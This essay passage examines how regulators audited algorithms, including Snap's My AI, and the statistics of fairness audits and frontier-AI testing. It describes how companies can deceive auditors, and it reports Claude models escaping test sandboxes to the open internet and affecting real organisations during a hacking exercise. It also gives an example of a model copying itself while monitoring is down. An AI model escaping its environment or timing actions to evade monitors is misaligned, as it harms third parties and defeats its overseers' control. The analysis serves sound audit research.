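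Snap dated its first assessment three days before the launch and wrote three more versions by the end of May. When the ICO asked informally to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO had relied largely on questions and answers in its benefits inquiry, but this time it used its legal powers to demand every version.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice. It had provisionally found that the assessments were inadequate and that Snap should have consulted the ICO. It proposed to make Snap stop using British users' data for My AI until Snap produced a compliant assessment. In its announcement, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the ICO warned readers not to conclude that Snap had broken the law.

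All four versions stated that a high risk to users aged 13 to 17 would remain and that Snap accepted it. Snap replied that the high rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said the company had judged the remaining risk to be medium, but someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody noticed in the later versions. The ICO observed that Snap had repeated an important error four times in a process Snap called rigorous, but it accepted the explanation and therefore found that Snap had not needed to consult it.

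The explanation may be true, but Snap offered it in response to the preliminary notice, and the ICO does not mention interviewing any of the engineers who built the chatbot.

Snap submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November 2023. On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied and that it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. The law requires an assessment before processing starts, but the ICO found compliance only "as of 22 November 2023", almost nine months after the launch. It called the earlier risk assessments "cursory" without making a final finding on whether they had broken the law. CAIDP's headline, *UK Privacy Watchdog Clears Snap's AI Chatbot After Review*, suggests a much broader clearance.

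### What Snap changed

| | First four versions, February to May 2023 | Fifth version, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratings | Single words without reasons | Seven risks, with reasons for each rating |
| Remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 | High | Medium or low in the examples the ICO gives |
| Measures specific to teenagers | None in the first two versions | Age signal to the model, clearer notice, information for parents, limits on homework help |
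| Other safeguards considered | None listed | Listed, with reasons for rejecting them |
| Number of users | Not given | Daily and monthly averages |

Many of these changes were to the document, not the chatbot. For example, Snap had told the ICO in July 2023 that it was already passing on whether a user was a teenager, so the fifth version partly described existing protections.

Some changes did reach users. In December 2023 Snap revised the notice people see when they first open My AI. Earlier that year it had moved a warning against sharing sensitive information from this notice to a support page, without recording why. By February 2024 parents could also turn off My AI on a teenager's account.

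### Whether anyone tested the answers

The first risk in the fifth assessment is that My AI may give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers. Snap rated the risk of teenagers seeing age-inappropriate content as high before safeguards and medium after. As one safeguard, Snap told the model when a user was under 18, so that it would respond suitably on subjects such as alcohol.

The ICO accepted that Snap had identified this safeguard and explained its purpose. Its decision does not report that the ICO sent My AI any messages to test whether the safeguard worked. The decision cites Snap's daily log of problems with My AI's responses, but only to show that the chatbot was handling sensitive data. Snap may have run its own tests, but the decision contains no results from any.

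The ICO also said it had not assessed whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data or kept it for too long. Snap had concluded that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with older online services. The ICO was satisfied that Snap had considered the question, but declined to endorse its conclusion. A court had earlier ruled that assessments like Snap's require "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry", so an assessment can comply with the law and still be wrong about a risk.

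An impact assessment is still useful evidence for an auditor because it records what a company claimed to know on a particular date and contains claims that others can test. An auditor could have opened accounts for fictional 14-year-olds, sent the chatbot messages about alcohol, drugs and sex, and counted the harmful answers with and without the age signal.

The auditor would need to send a lot of messages. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful. An auditor who sends 300 messages has a 74 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers, and sending 3,000 lowers that chance to 5 percent. If 100,000 teenagers each sent ten such messages, they would receive about 1,000 harmful answers. Readers can't tell from Snap's "medium" rating whether the real rate is higher or lower than one in 1,000.

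### What the FTC alleged and what it left out

The *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) is three paragraphs long. The FTC had been checking whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement and also looked for other violations. It announced that it had "reason to believe" Snap was violating or about to violate the law, and that its complaint concerned My AI and the "allegedly resulting risks and harms" to young users.

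The FTC did not say what the chatbot had told users, who had been harmed, or whether its staff had tested the answers. The type of case was also unclear. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) described a potential child privacy lawsuit, while a dissenting commissioner disclosed that the complaint relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

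The referral does not prove harm, because "reason to believe" is a threshold for starting a case. The FTC has to refer cases to the Justice Department when it seeks civil penalties or accuses a company of violating a settlement. Snap told Reuters that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence" (*US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot*, 2025). Outsiders cannot judge that claim without seeing the complaint.

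The FTC voted 3–0 to issue the statement, with two commissioners absent. One of them, Ferguson (2025), wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He said he could not give a detailed analysis while the complaint was secret. His objection could be correct even if My AI had harmed teenagers, because the law might not make Snap liable for that harm.

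The other dissent was *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025). Holyoak objected to the FTC voting on enforcement cases four days before a new president took office. She warned that rushed or incomplete investigations could cause problems in court, but did not discuss the evidence about My AI.

### What has happened since

Eight months after the referral, Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter told CNBC, "We don't know what has happened to that complaint", according to Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint* (2025). By then Ferguson was the FTC's chair. The same month, the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots and their effects on children, AP News (2025) reported.

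States have disclosed more than the FTC. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, mainly over other features but also over My AI. *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*, a state press release from Utah Policy, says that senior engineering managers at Snap called the rollout "reckless" because the chatbot hadn't been tested enough, and that employees warned it could be "tricked into saying just about anything".

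If Utah has quoted these people fairly, their remarks support the ICO's provisional criticism of the early assessments. Snap's executive told the ICO that the company had dealt with every high risk before the launch, and the remarks make that harder to accept without further evidence. They do not show that the executive lied, because managers may disagree with a company's conclusion. They are also little evidence of the quality of the fifth assessment, which Snap wrote months later.

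According to News From The States, the complaint also describes My AI suggesting sexual remarks that a 15-year-old test user could make to her adult teacher. The tester had asked for help to "push the boundaries". The exchange shows that the safeguards could fail when a user made such a request, but not how often they failed or whether a real teenager was harmed.

Snap tried to stop Utah's case by suing the state in federal court. A judge dismissed Snap's suit in March 2026 to avoid interfering with the state case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). She did not decide whether Utah's allegations were true.

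West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that the state alleges Snap released My AI to minors after only brief testing. The state cites reported tests in which the chatbot claimed to be a 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old. It also cites the Washington Post's report of a conversation about a 31-year-old man. This appears to be the same conversation as in Utah's complaint, but West Virginia gives the girl's age as 12. A court would need the original transcripts to resolve such differences.

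### Why both regulators could be right

Suppose a pool manager writes a safety plan that identifies drowning as a serious risk and requires two lifeguards at all times. One inspector reads the plan and approves it. Another visits the pool and finds no lifeguards. Both can be right, because a good plan does not guarantee that anyone follows it or that it works.

The ICO asked whether Snap's document met a data protection duty on 22 November 2023, and it was probably right to conclude that the fifth version did. The FTC asked whether Snap's conduct broke American consumer law and put young people at risk. If My AI often gave teenagers dangerous advice, the FTC could be right even if the ICO was also right about the document.

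The FTC could also be wrong. It has not published its investigators' findings, so the referral gives outsiders little reason to change their view of the chatbot. The ICO's decision also gives parents little reason to think My AI is safe.

### How long a finding about a chatbot lasts

The ICO's finding about the fifth assessment concerns one document on one date, so it can remain correct indefinitely, but it becomes less informative about My AI each time Snap changes the chatbot.

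| Part of My AI | Known change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The ICO described OpenAI's technology; by September 2025 My AI used OpenAI and Google models, according to Benzinga | Different answers to the same message |
| Ways to send messages | Snap added voice notes between the fourth and fifth assessments | New kinds of personal data |
| First-use notice | Snap revised it in December 2023, after the date on which the ICO found compliance | Users may share less sensitive information |
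| Parental controls | Parents could switch My AI off by February 2024 | Fewer teenagers may use it |

Snap can also change its instructions to the model or its list of blocked terms without users noticing. The ICO blacked out the details of both in the published decision, so outsiders could not compare them with later versions. A small change can have unintended side effects. For example, an instruction to sound warmer might make the chatbot more willing to keep a teenager's secrets.

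Data protection law requires organisations to review an assessment when the risk changes, but Snap has to notice the change first. A regulator could make changes easier to notice by recording which version of the model, instructions and filters it had examined, and by requiring Snap to repeat an agreed set of tests whenever it changed any of them. The regulator would need to keep some test messages secret, or Snap could adjust the chatbot to pass the tests without making it safer in other conversations.

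Evidence against My AI also goes out of date. The answers from March 2023 can help show what Snap exposed teenagers to at launch, which matters if a court is deciding penalties for that period. The states would have to test the current version to show that My AI is dangerous in December 2026.

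## What made the evidence convincing or weak across the cases

The ICO published far more of its reasoning about Snap than New York's financial regulator did about Apple Card. But readers learned less about Snap's product than about Apple Card, because the ICO examined a risk assessment while the New York regulator analysed decisions about real customers. The table compares all seven cases in this way.

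| Case | Question asked | Who supplied the data | What the investigator tested | Published result | Could outsiders recompute it? | Other or later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Did Goldman discriminate against women in New York? | Goldman and Apple; complainants | Regression on nearly 400,000 applications; reasons for each complainant's result | 18-page report without coefficients or average limits | No | Federal penalties over disputed charges and marketing, none over sex discrimination |
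| New York hiring tools | Had 32 companies followed the audit rules? | The companies' own postings | City staff read the postings | A count of one problem | Yes, from the same postings | State auditors counted at least 17 potential violations |
| UK benefits model | Did algorithms harm claimants (ICO)? Did this model disadvantage protected European citizens (IMA)? | DWP, councils and suppliers | Answers, documents and classified data | Short statements | No | DWP's 2025 figures: referral 2.27 times as likely for non-UK nationals |
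| Robodebt | Did the department run the system fairly and explain it? | Two departments; complainants | Individual complaints and documents, but no random sample of debts | Full report with case histories | No | Federal Court ruling that the scheme was unlawful; A$746 million in refunds |
| Dutch exam software | Did VU disadvantage one student because of her skin colour? | VU and Proctorio | VU's comparison of her log-ins with other students' | Ruling without the logs | No, though her supporters could read the analysis | A broadcaster's photo test, days before the ruling, found worse detection of Black faces |
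| Tesla Autosteer | Did Autopilot have a safety defect? | Tesla; NHTSA's own brake tests | Brakes, crashes, safeguards and a rough crash rate | Report with two crash rates | Only after a lawsuit | Crash rates unreliable; recall of two million cars |
| Snap's My AI | Did Snap's fifth risk assessment meet data protection law? | Snap | The document, not the chatbot's answers | Long decision with parts blacked out | No | FTC referral and state lawsuits, but no court ruling on harm |

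### What the cases require of an investigator

An investigator should address the complaint people made, or say plainly that the investigation answers a different question. Hansson complained about the outcome for his wife, but the New York department reported on women and men with equivalent credit records. Researchers can narrow a complaint too. Chien and colleagues list Apple Card among the cases in which an algorithm allegedly used a protected characteristic explicitly, which is not what Hansson told Bloomberg. In New York City and Australia, officials checked paperwork and administration while the public worried about fairness and legality. Answering the original complaint does not always end the dispute. In the Dutch case, the Institute ruled on exactly what had happened to Pocornie, but the dispute continued because other people wanted to know about the software.

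Investigators also need to check data at its source. Payroll records would have exposed Robodebt's false debts, and individual Tesla records would have revealed the missing miles. Data can be incomplete even when nobody intends to deceive. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded everything that two test accounts saw on TikTok and Meta's platforms during two election periods, then tried to retrieve the same posts through the companies' official channels for researchers. Posts and details were systematically missing because the companies had narrowed what the channels covered, removed descriptive data and restricted how researchers could use the channels. Researchers who used only those channels could not have measured how much was missing.

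The Apple Card case is a reason not to make this an absolute rule, because Goldman supplied the data and the finding on intentional discrimination is probably right anyway. The credit decisions predated the complaints. An investigator who can't check everything at source should prefer records created for another purpose before the investigation began.

A test is good evidence only if its result would probably have been different if the accusation were true. Snap's fifth risk assessment could have been the same whether My AI gave harmful advice once in 100 answers or once in a million. Pocornie's quick log-ins could have looked the same whether or not she needed the lamp. By contrast, NHTSA's second Tesla investigation used video to see how long a hazard had been visible, which could have shown that drivers had no time to react. Useful tests don't have to be statistical. The New York Comptroller's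 staff found their 17 potential violations largely by reading the audits more carefully than the city had.

Published methods and results let other people find mistakes. Outsiders corrected NHTSA's crash rate once they had the data, and readers could see from DWP's ratios that the model was wrong more often about older claimants. But many of the figures that New York City makes employers publish are hard to interpret. In 54 percent of the hiring audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula. Auditors had generally disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Some tables gave a selection rate that did not match the applicant numbers beside it. Publication helps most when a reader can redo the calculation from individual records. Where privacy prevents that, the investigator can publish counts for each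 group, before and after any adjustment.

An investigator's independence has to extend to the questions, the evidence and the final wording. Glenn's office was independent of the departments it was investigating, but the departments controlled which legal advice it saw and commented on its draft. Independence is also neither necessary nor sufficient for sound evidence. DWP's own analysts measured the nationality gap when neither watchdog had published a figure for it, and NHTSA miscounted the miles even though it was independent of Tesla.

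People who think an algorithm has wronged them need somewhere to take an individual complaint. Glenn learned from complaints how large Robodebt's errors could be, and the New York department found in them particular credit decisions to question, which a regression would have hidden in an average. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum heard that organisations sometimes do too little after an audit, particularly because the people affected have no means of redress. But complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is, as the New York hiring case shows.

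A finding about software needs an expiry date because the software can change. Tesla and Snap both changed their products after the investigations, and DWP promised to retrain its model. DWP withheld even the model's name and version number from its transparency record, so readers can't match a finding to the version in use. New York City requires a new hiring audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found that new reports replaced old ones at the same web address. Some 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

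An expiry date would not have fixed the Robodebt report, because income averaging was already unlawful when Glenn published it. Repeating an investigation helps when the system has changed, but the new investigation can leave out the same thing as the first, as the Ombudsman's 2019 follow-up did.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Before collecting data, an auditor can calculate how many people a test needs. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want 80 percent power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. For selection rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

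n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. A stricter false-alarm limit or higher power would raise it.

If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or 385 people per group. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so an auditor would plan for about 390. If the tool instead selects 5 percent of men and 4 percent of women, the auditor needs about 6,700 people per group. The tool selects women at 80 percent of the men's rate in both cases, but detecting the difference takes about 17 times as many people when selection is rare.

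With only 40 men and 40 women, the auditor would detect the fall from 50 to 40 percent about one time in seven. The auditor would therefore most likely report "no significant difference" whether or not the tool was fair.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. An equivalence test deals with both problems. The auditor first sets a limit, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then runs two tests, one to rule out a gap beyond the limit in the men's favour and the other to rule out one in the women's favour. If both succeed at the 5 percent level, the auditor can report that the gap is smaller than the limit. Equivalently, the auditor can calculate a 90 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap, and check that all of it lies within the limit. The table uses a limit of five percentage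 points.

| People per group | Men selected | Women selected | 90 percent interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference? | Smaller than five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 35% | −3 to 33 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 50% | 49% | −1.6 to 3.6 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 50% | 48% | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 50% | 42% | 5.4 to 10.6 | Yes | No |

The samples of 40 and the samples of 2,000 with a one-point gap both produce "no significant difference", but only the samples of 2,000 support a reassuring conclusion. The samples of 20,000 show that a difference can be real but small.

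Showing that a gap between groups is small takes more data than many auditors have. If a tool selects exactly half of each group, an auditor needs about 1,700 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap is under five percentage points, and about 10,700 per group to show that it is under two. The New York department had enough applications to run such a test on Apple Card, but it did not state a limit for the gap.

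The limit is also a choice about fairness, and a generous limit can allow a large disparity. An auditor who used the four-fifths rule could accept a tool that selected 50 percent of 100,000 men and 41 percent of 100,000 women. At the men's rate, the tool would have selected 9,000 more women. An auditee that chose its own limit after seeing the results could make almost any result pass, so a regulator should set the limit before the results are known.

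DWP checked only whether the estimate fell between 0.80 and 1.25. This was similar to an equivalence test but more lenient, because an equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to fall inside the range. An estimate of 1.22 with an interval from 1.15 to 1.29 would not receive DWP's label but would fail an equivalence test.

The two kinds of test also differ when evidence is scarce. An auditee with few records will often pass a test for significant differences because the test has little power to detect them. The same auditee will fail an equivalence test until it produces more evidence, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the system is fair.

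### How an unfair system can pass an audit

Australian officials hid legal advice from the Ombudsman, but nobody has shown that a company in these cases altered its algorithm or data to deceive an investigator. Outside these cases, Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers have since worked out how a company could deceive a fairness audit in a similar way, and how much an auditor could do to counter it.

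The simplest trick is to choose which records the auditor sees. Suppose a bank approves 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.60. It sends the auditor records for 100 men, of whom it approved 45, and 100 women, of whom it approved 36. Every record is genuine, but the ratio in the sample is 0.80. Even someone who knew the true rates could not call the sample suspicious, because random samples of 100 often differ from the true rate by five or six points. If the bank sent records for 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same 45 and 36 percent approval rates, a regulator with the full data would notice, because random samples of that size rarely differ so much.

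Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tried more sophisticated versions on seven standard datasets. They trained a model on each, then built samples that looked as fair as possible while still resembling the full data. They also compared each sample with the full data using seven statistical tests, as a regulator might. For four of the datasets, the table gives the best impact ratio a sample reached without any of the seven tests detecting it.

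| Data | True impact ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10 percent sample | Best undetected ratio, 20 percent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income, US census surveys | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Adult census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

The researchers could make the bank fraud model look perfectly fair in a 10 percent sample. The positive outcome occurred in only about 1 percent of that dataset, so they had to alter very few cases. In the health coverage data, they could hide almost none of the unfairness. Doubling the sample made cheating harder in all four datasets, and Lafargue and colleagues call sample size the most effective practical defence. They also advise regulators to combine several tests and not to let the auditee pick the sample freely.

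The regulator had access to the full dataset, which many auditors lack. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether a sample is representative and would do better to draw a random one.

Auditors can also select favourable evidence themselves. Gerchick and colleagues discuss the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors try different data or models and report whichever gives the best figures.

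Even if a company cannot choose the records used in an audit, it may be able to recognise the auditor's queries and give them fairer decisions than its customers receive. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studied a defence in which the auditor holds examples with known correct answers. A company that changes its decisions to look fair will tend to get more of these wrong, and too many errors will expose it.

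The researchers proved that this defence fails if the company knows what the auditor will accept as plausible, because it can then pick answers that are both plausible and fair. An auditor who relies on a public dataset is therefore easy to fool. Even when the auditor's examples were secret, they could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points in experiments with celebrity photographs and US census data.

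To hide a ten-point gap between 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a company has to change about 100 of its 2,000 answers, or 5 percent. If models get 15 percent of answers wrong on a difficult task even without tampering, the extra errors may not stand out. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the audit to as many as 5,000 examples in four set-ups. The gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero only when the task was to recognise a smile. Good models make few mistakes about smiles, so altered answers are easier to spot.

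Finally, a company can pass honestly and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage it could do if it had to keep its answers the same only for the people the auditor had checked. Let *N* be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap between two groups, and *B* the number the auditor checks. However cleverly the auditor chooses them, the company can widen the gap by at least:

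(N − B) ÷ size of the larger group

A company that approves half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women could create a gap by approving the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 approved women, so *N* is 1,000. After an audit of 200 people, it could still create a gap of (1,000 − 200) ÷ 1,000, or 80 percentage points. An audit of 900 would allow a gap of 10 points.

A real lender is unlikely to approve nearly every man and reject nearly every woman, because it would lose money and customers would notice. The formula also assumes the company can treat every person as a separate exception. When Verma and colleagues used ordinary models, the gaps were smaller than the formula allows. Larger audits still reduced the gaps but did not remove them.

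They also found that checking the people whose decisions the company could most easily reverse restricts later changes, but may lead the auditor to misjudge the current gap because those people do not represent everyone. When the researchers also required the sample to measure the gap accurately, the company had more room to cheat.

The case these results make against one-off audits depends on what the company knows. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assumed that the platform could identify every audit query and saw them all at once. They note that auditors usually send queries one at a time, which makes cheating harder. An auditor could also use ordinary customer accounts, keep the test examples secret and return without notice to check new people. A new sample of 50 men and 50 women would clearly show an 80-point gap.

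### What financial auditors promise

Financial auditors have dealt with similar problems for much longer. Under international auditing standards, they seek "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, that a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors choose a threshold for materiality when they plan the work, much as an equivalence test needs a limit set in advance. They can also check data at its source by asking a client's bank to confirm a balance directly.

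Accountants also offer a review, which is cheaper than an audit and gives only limited assurance. The accountant mainly asks questions and compares figures, then reports that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. The ICO's finding of no evidence of harm in the welfare system is closer to a review than to an audit. If regulators labelled their findings by level of assurance, readers could distinguish an inquiry based on questions from a regression on 400,000 applications.

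Financial auditing is an established, regulated profession with clearly defined rules, as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes, and algorithm auditing is not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says that New York City's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an attempt to fill this gap with explicit criteria for the city's audits, drawn partly from the law and partly from the auditors' own experience. That is reasonable in a young field, but financial auditors do not usually write the rules their clients have to meet.

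Passing an assessment is even weaker evidence when the company sets its own criteria. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the privacy assessments that the FTC often requires after a settlement. These assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times during the same period.

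Even good financial audits disappoint people who expect them to uncover every fraud. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects and what auditors deliver the "expectation gap". In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided it into unreasonable public expectations, inadequate standards and auditors' failure to meet existing standards.

All three causes appear in the cases. Headlines that NHTSA had cleared Tesla raised unreasonable expectations. New York City's rule on pooled data is an inadequate standard. The city's staff failed to meet an existing standard when they skipped their enforcement procedure.

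### Whether audits and certificates change trust

How well an audit or certificate persuades people may not reflect how sound it is. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. A label certifying that an AI system was trustworthy increased people's trust in it and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about the AI's performance.

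*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system. Participants who trusted the organisation issuing the seal did trust the system more. If this holds generally, a clearance may do little to reassure people who already distrust the regulator.

Both studies measured what people said about a label, and neither tested whether their trust was justified. They are also weak evidence about disputes like the seven here, in which many people had already heard an accusation. A more useful experiment would give readers an account of a disputed algorithm and a randomly assigned audit, either sound or flawed, with or without its figures. Researchers could then see whether publishing figures helped readers trust the sound audit more than the flawed one. To detect a rise from 40 to 50 percent in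 the share who trust a finding, they would need about 390 readers in each of the four groups.

A company's response to an audit may matter as much as the audit. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The 89-page report, published in 2020, was severe, according to the German Marshall Fund. Civil rights groups that had demanded the audit were still sceptical, and Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the report "a road map without a vehicle". They objected that Facebook had made no firm commitment to act on the report, not that its evidence was weak.

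More openness can also reduce trust, and it should when people learn of a real disparity. After DWP published its figures, Big Brother Watch cited internal analyses that had found disparities in several of DWP's pilot tools as well as in the advances model.

### The case for confidentiality

Some secrecy protects people. Publishing 400,000 credit applications would expose the applicants' debts and incomes, and even a table can identify someone if one of its groups has only two or three members. Secrecy can also protect a company's investment in its model and keep fraudsters from learning how to avoid detection.

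Auditors, too, need to keep some details secret. The defence that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied works only if the company does not know the auditor's examples, and Lafargue and colleagues found that an auditee could cheat most effectively if it knew which statistical tests the regulator would run. An auditor can still be open by publishing the general method in advance and the details afterwards, then using new examples in the next audit.

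Confidentiality may also encourage companies to look for problems. After the Comptroller criticised New York City's enforcement, the law firm DLA Piper suggested that employers consider reviewing their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which may protect the review from disclosure. An employer that expected to publish every flaw might not commission the review. But if employers keep bad results private and post good ones, the public record will make the tools look better than they are.

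These arguments justify withholding some material, but seldom all of it. Publishing Goldman's average credit limits, Tesla's mileage readings and DWP's results by age group would have revealed little sensitive information.

An investigator can give trusted outsiders access to material that has to stay secret. The hiring software company pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues this kind of access, and they could then report disparities without publishing the applicants' details. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has suggested secure ways for auditors, academics and campaigners to share what they find with regulators. It also thinks regulators may have a role in securing auditors' access to systems and in accrediting auditors.

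However, outsiders need enough access to answer the question. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the social network X from outside, using the part of its code that was available. The auditors were left with a list of questions they could not answer, because they could not interview X's engineers or see undisclosed settings. The losses Bekavac and Mayer measured are a similar reason for caution about data that a company has filtered first.

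Outsiders also need permission to publish their conclusions. Without it, their access does little to help anyone else judge the finding, as happened with the IMA and DWP's classified data.

Cryptography may eventually reduce the conflict between a company's secrecy and an auditor's need for proof. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention methods that would let a company prove it is answering an auditor's queries faithfully. These methods need the company's cooperation and impose technical restrictions, and companies have not yet adopted them. Even with these methods, a company could faithfully apply an unfair model or give the auditor an unrepresentative set of people.

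### The clearances that everyone accepted

All seven clearances led to a public dispute, so it is risky to infer what causes distrust from what they have in common. In most of them the auditee supplied much of the data, but that may be just as common among clearances that nobody challenged, in which case it would not explain why people disputed these seven.

The requirements above are therefore based on how particular kinds of evidence fail. The mileage missing from NHTSA's data would have inflated the earlier crash rate even if nobody had sued for the data, and a sample of 40 people would be too small no matter how satisfied the applicants were. But the cases can't show which requirement would prevent the most mistakes.

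The amount of later evidence also varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the original finding. Robodebt got a Royal Commission because the government changed, and a small company spent almost two years getting Tesla's data. Nobody has reported a second analysis of Goldman's underwriting, so the lack of contrary evidence about Apple Card is less reassuring than it would be if someone had looked as hard.

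A better study would draw cases at random from a regulator's complete list of closed investigations, including those that had attracted no complaints or press coverage. A new team would re-examine each case with full access to the evidence. The team could then count how many findings were wrong and check whether findings that met more of the requirements were wrong less often.

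## What a credible audit of frontier AI would have to show

In most of the seven cases, an investigator could have checked a sample of past events, such as credit decisions, welfare debts or crashes. An auditor of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that develop them, often can't do this. The harms that worry people most, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control, may be very rare or may never have happened.

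Frontier models also do a much wider range of tasks than the earlier systems. Goldman's model decided who could borrow and how much. A single frontier model can debug software, answer a parent's questions about a fever and work for hours on a company's network with little supervision. A good audit result on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how the model will behave on the others.

Frontier AI audits also often lack an agreed pass mark. Hiring auditors can use the four-fifths rule, a crude guide to which ratios to worry about. Nobody has set a comparable figure for how often a model may break into a computer unrelated to its task.

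If a harm has never happened, auditors can still test parts of the developer's argument that it won't. They can measure whether the model can cause the harm, how often it tries to in staged situations, and how often the safeguards stop it. To combine these results, they need to know whether the model's attempts and the safeguards' failures are related. Suppose a model tries to copy itself to another computer in 1 percent of tasks, and the monitoring system is down during 1 percent of tasks. An attempt goes unnoticed in one task in 10,000 if the two are unrelated, but in one task in 100 if the model tries only when the monitoring is down.

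### What no failures in 1,000 tests can show

An auditor gives a model 1,000 tasks, and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The auditor then looks for the highest rate that would still produce 1,000 clean results 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percent

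If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails in no more than about 0.3 percent of such tasks. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. A 0.3 percent failure rate would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
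|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But showing by testing alone that a disaster happens less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without one. A rate of 3,000 failures in a million uses may be tolerable if the failures are bland recipes, but not if they are intrusions into other people's computers.

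The calculation also requires the tests to be independent. If the auditor wrote only 50 tasks and ran each 20 times, and the model always behaves the same way on the same task, the 1,000 clean results provide no more evidence than 50 would. The upper limit then rises from 0.3 percent to 5.8 percent.

### When tests differ from real use

The bound applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests, each of them a short question, but 5 percent of its real uses are long tasks on a live network. If it does something dangerous in one in five of those long tasks, it would fail 10,000 times in a million uses, over three times the apparent bound.

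According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests on its Claude models and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. The incidents covered six runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who checked 1,000 of the runs at random would have had a 96 percent chance of missing all six.

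The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas in the earlier incidents Claude got it through a mistake. The models and tasks also differed. An auditor who had used the rate of the earlier incidents to predict the result of AISI's exercise would have expected no incidents.

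Neither rate describes what customers experience, because in both cases the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

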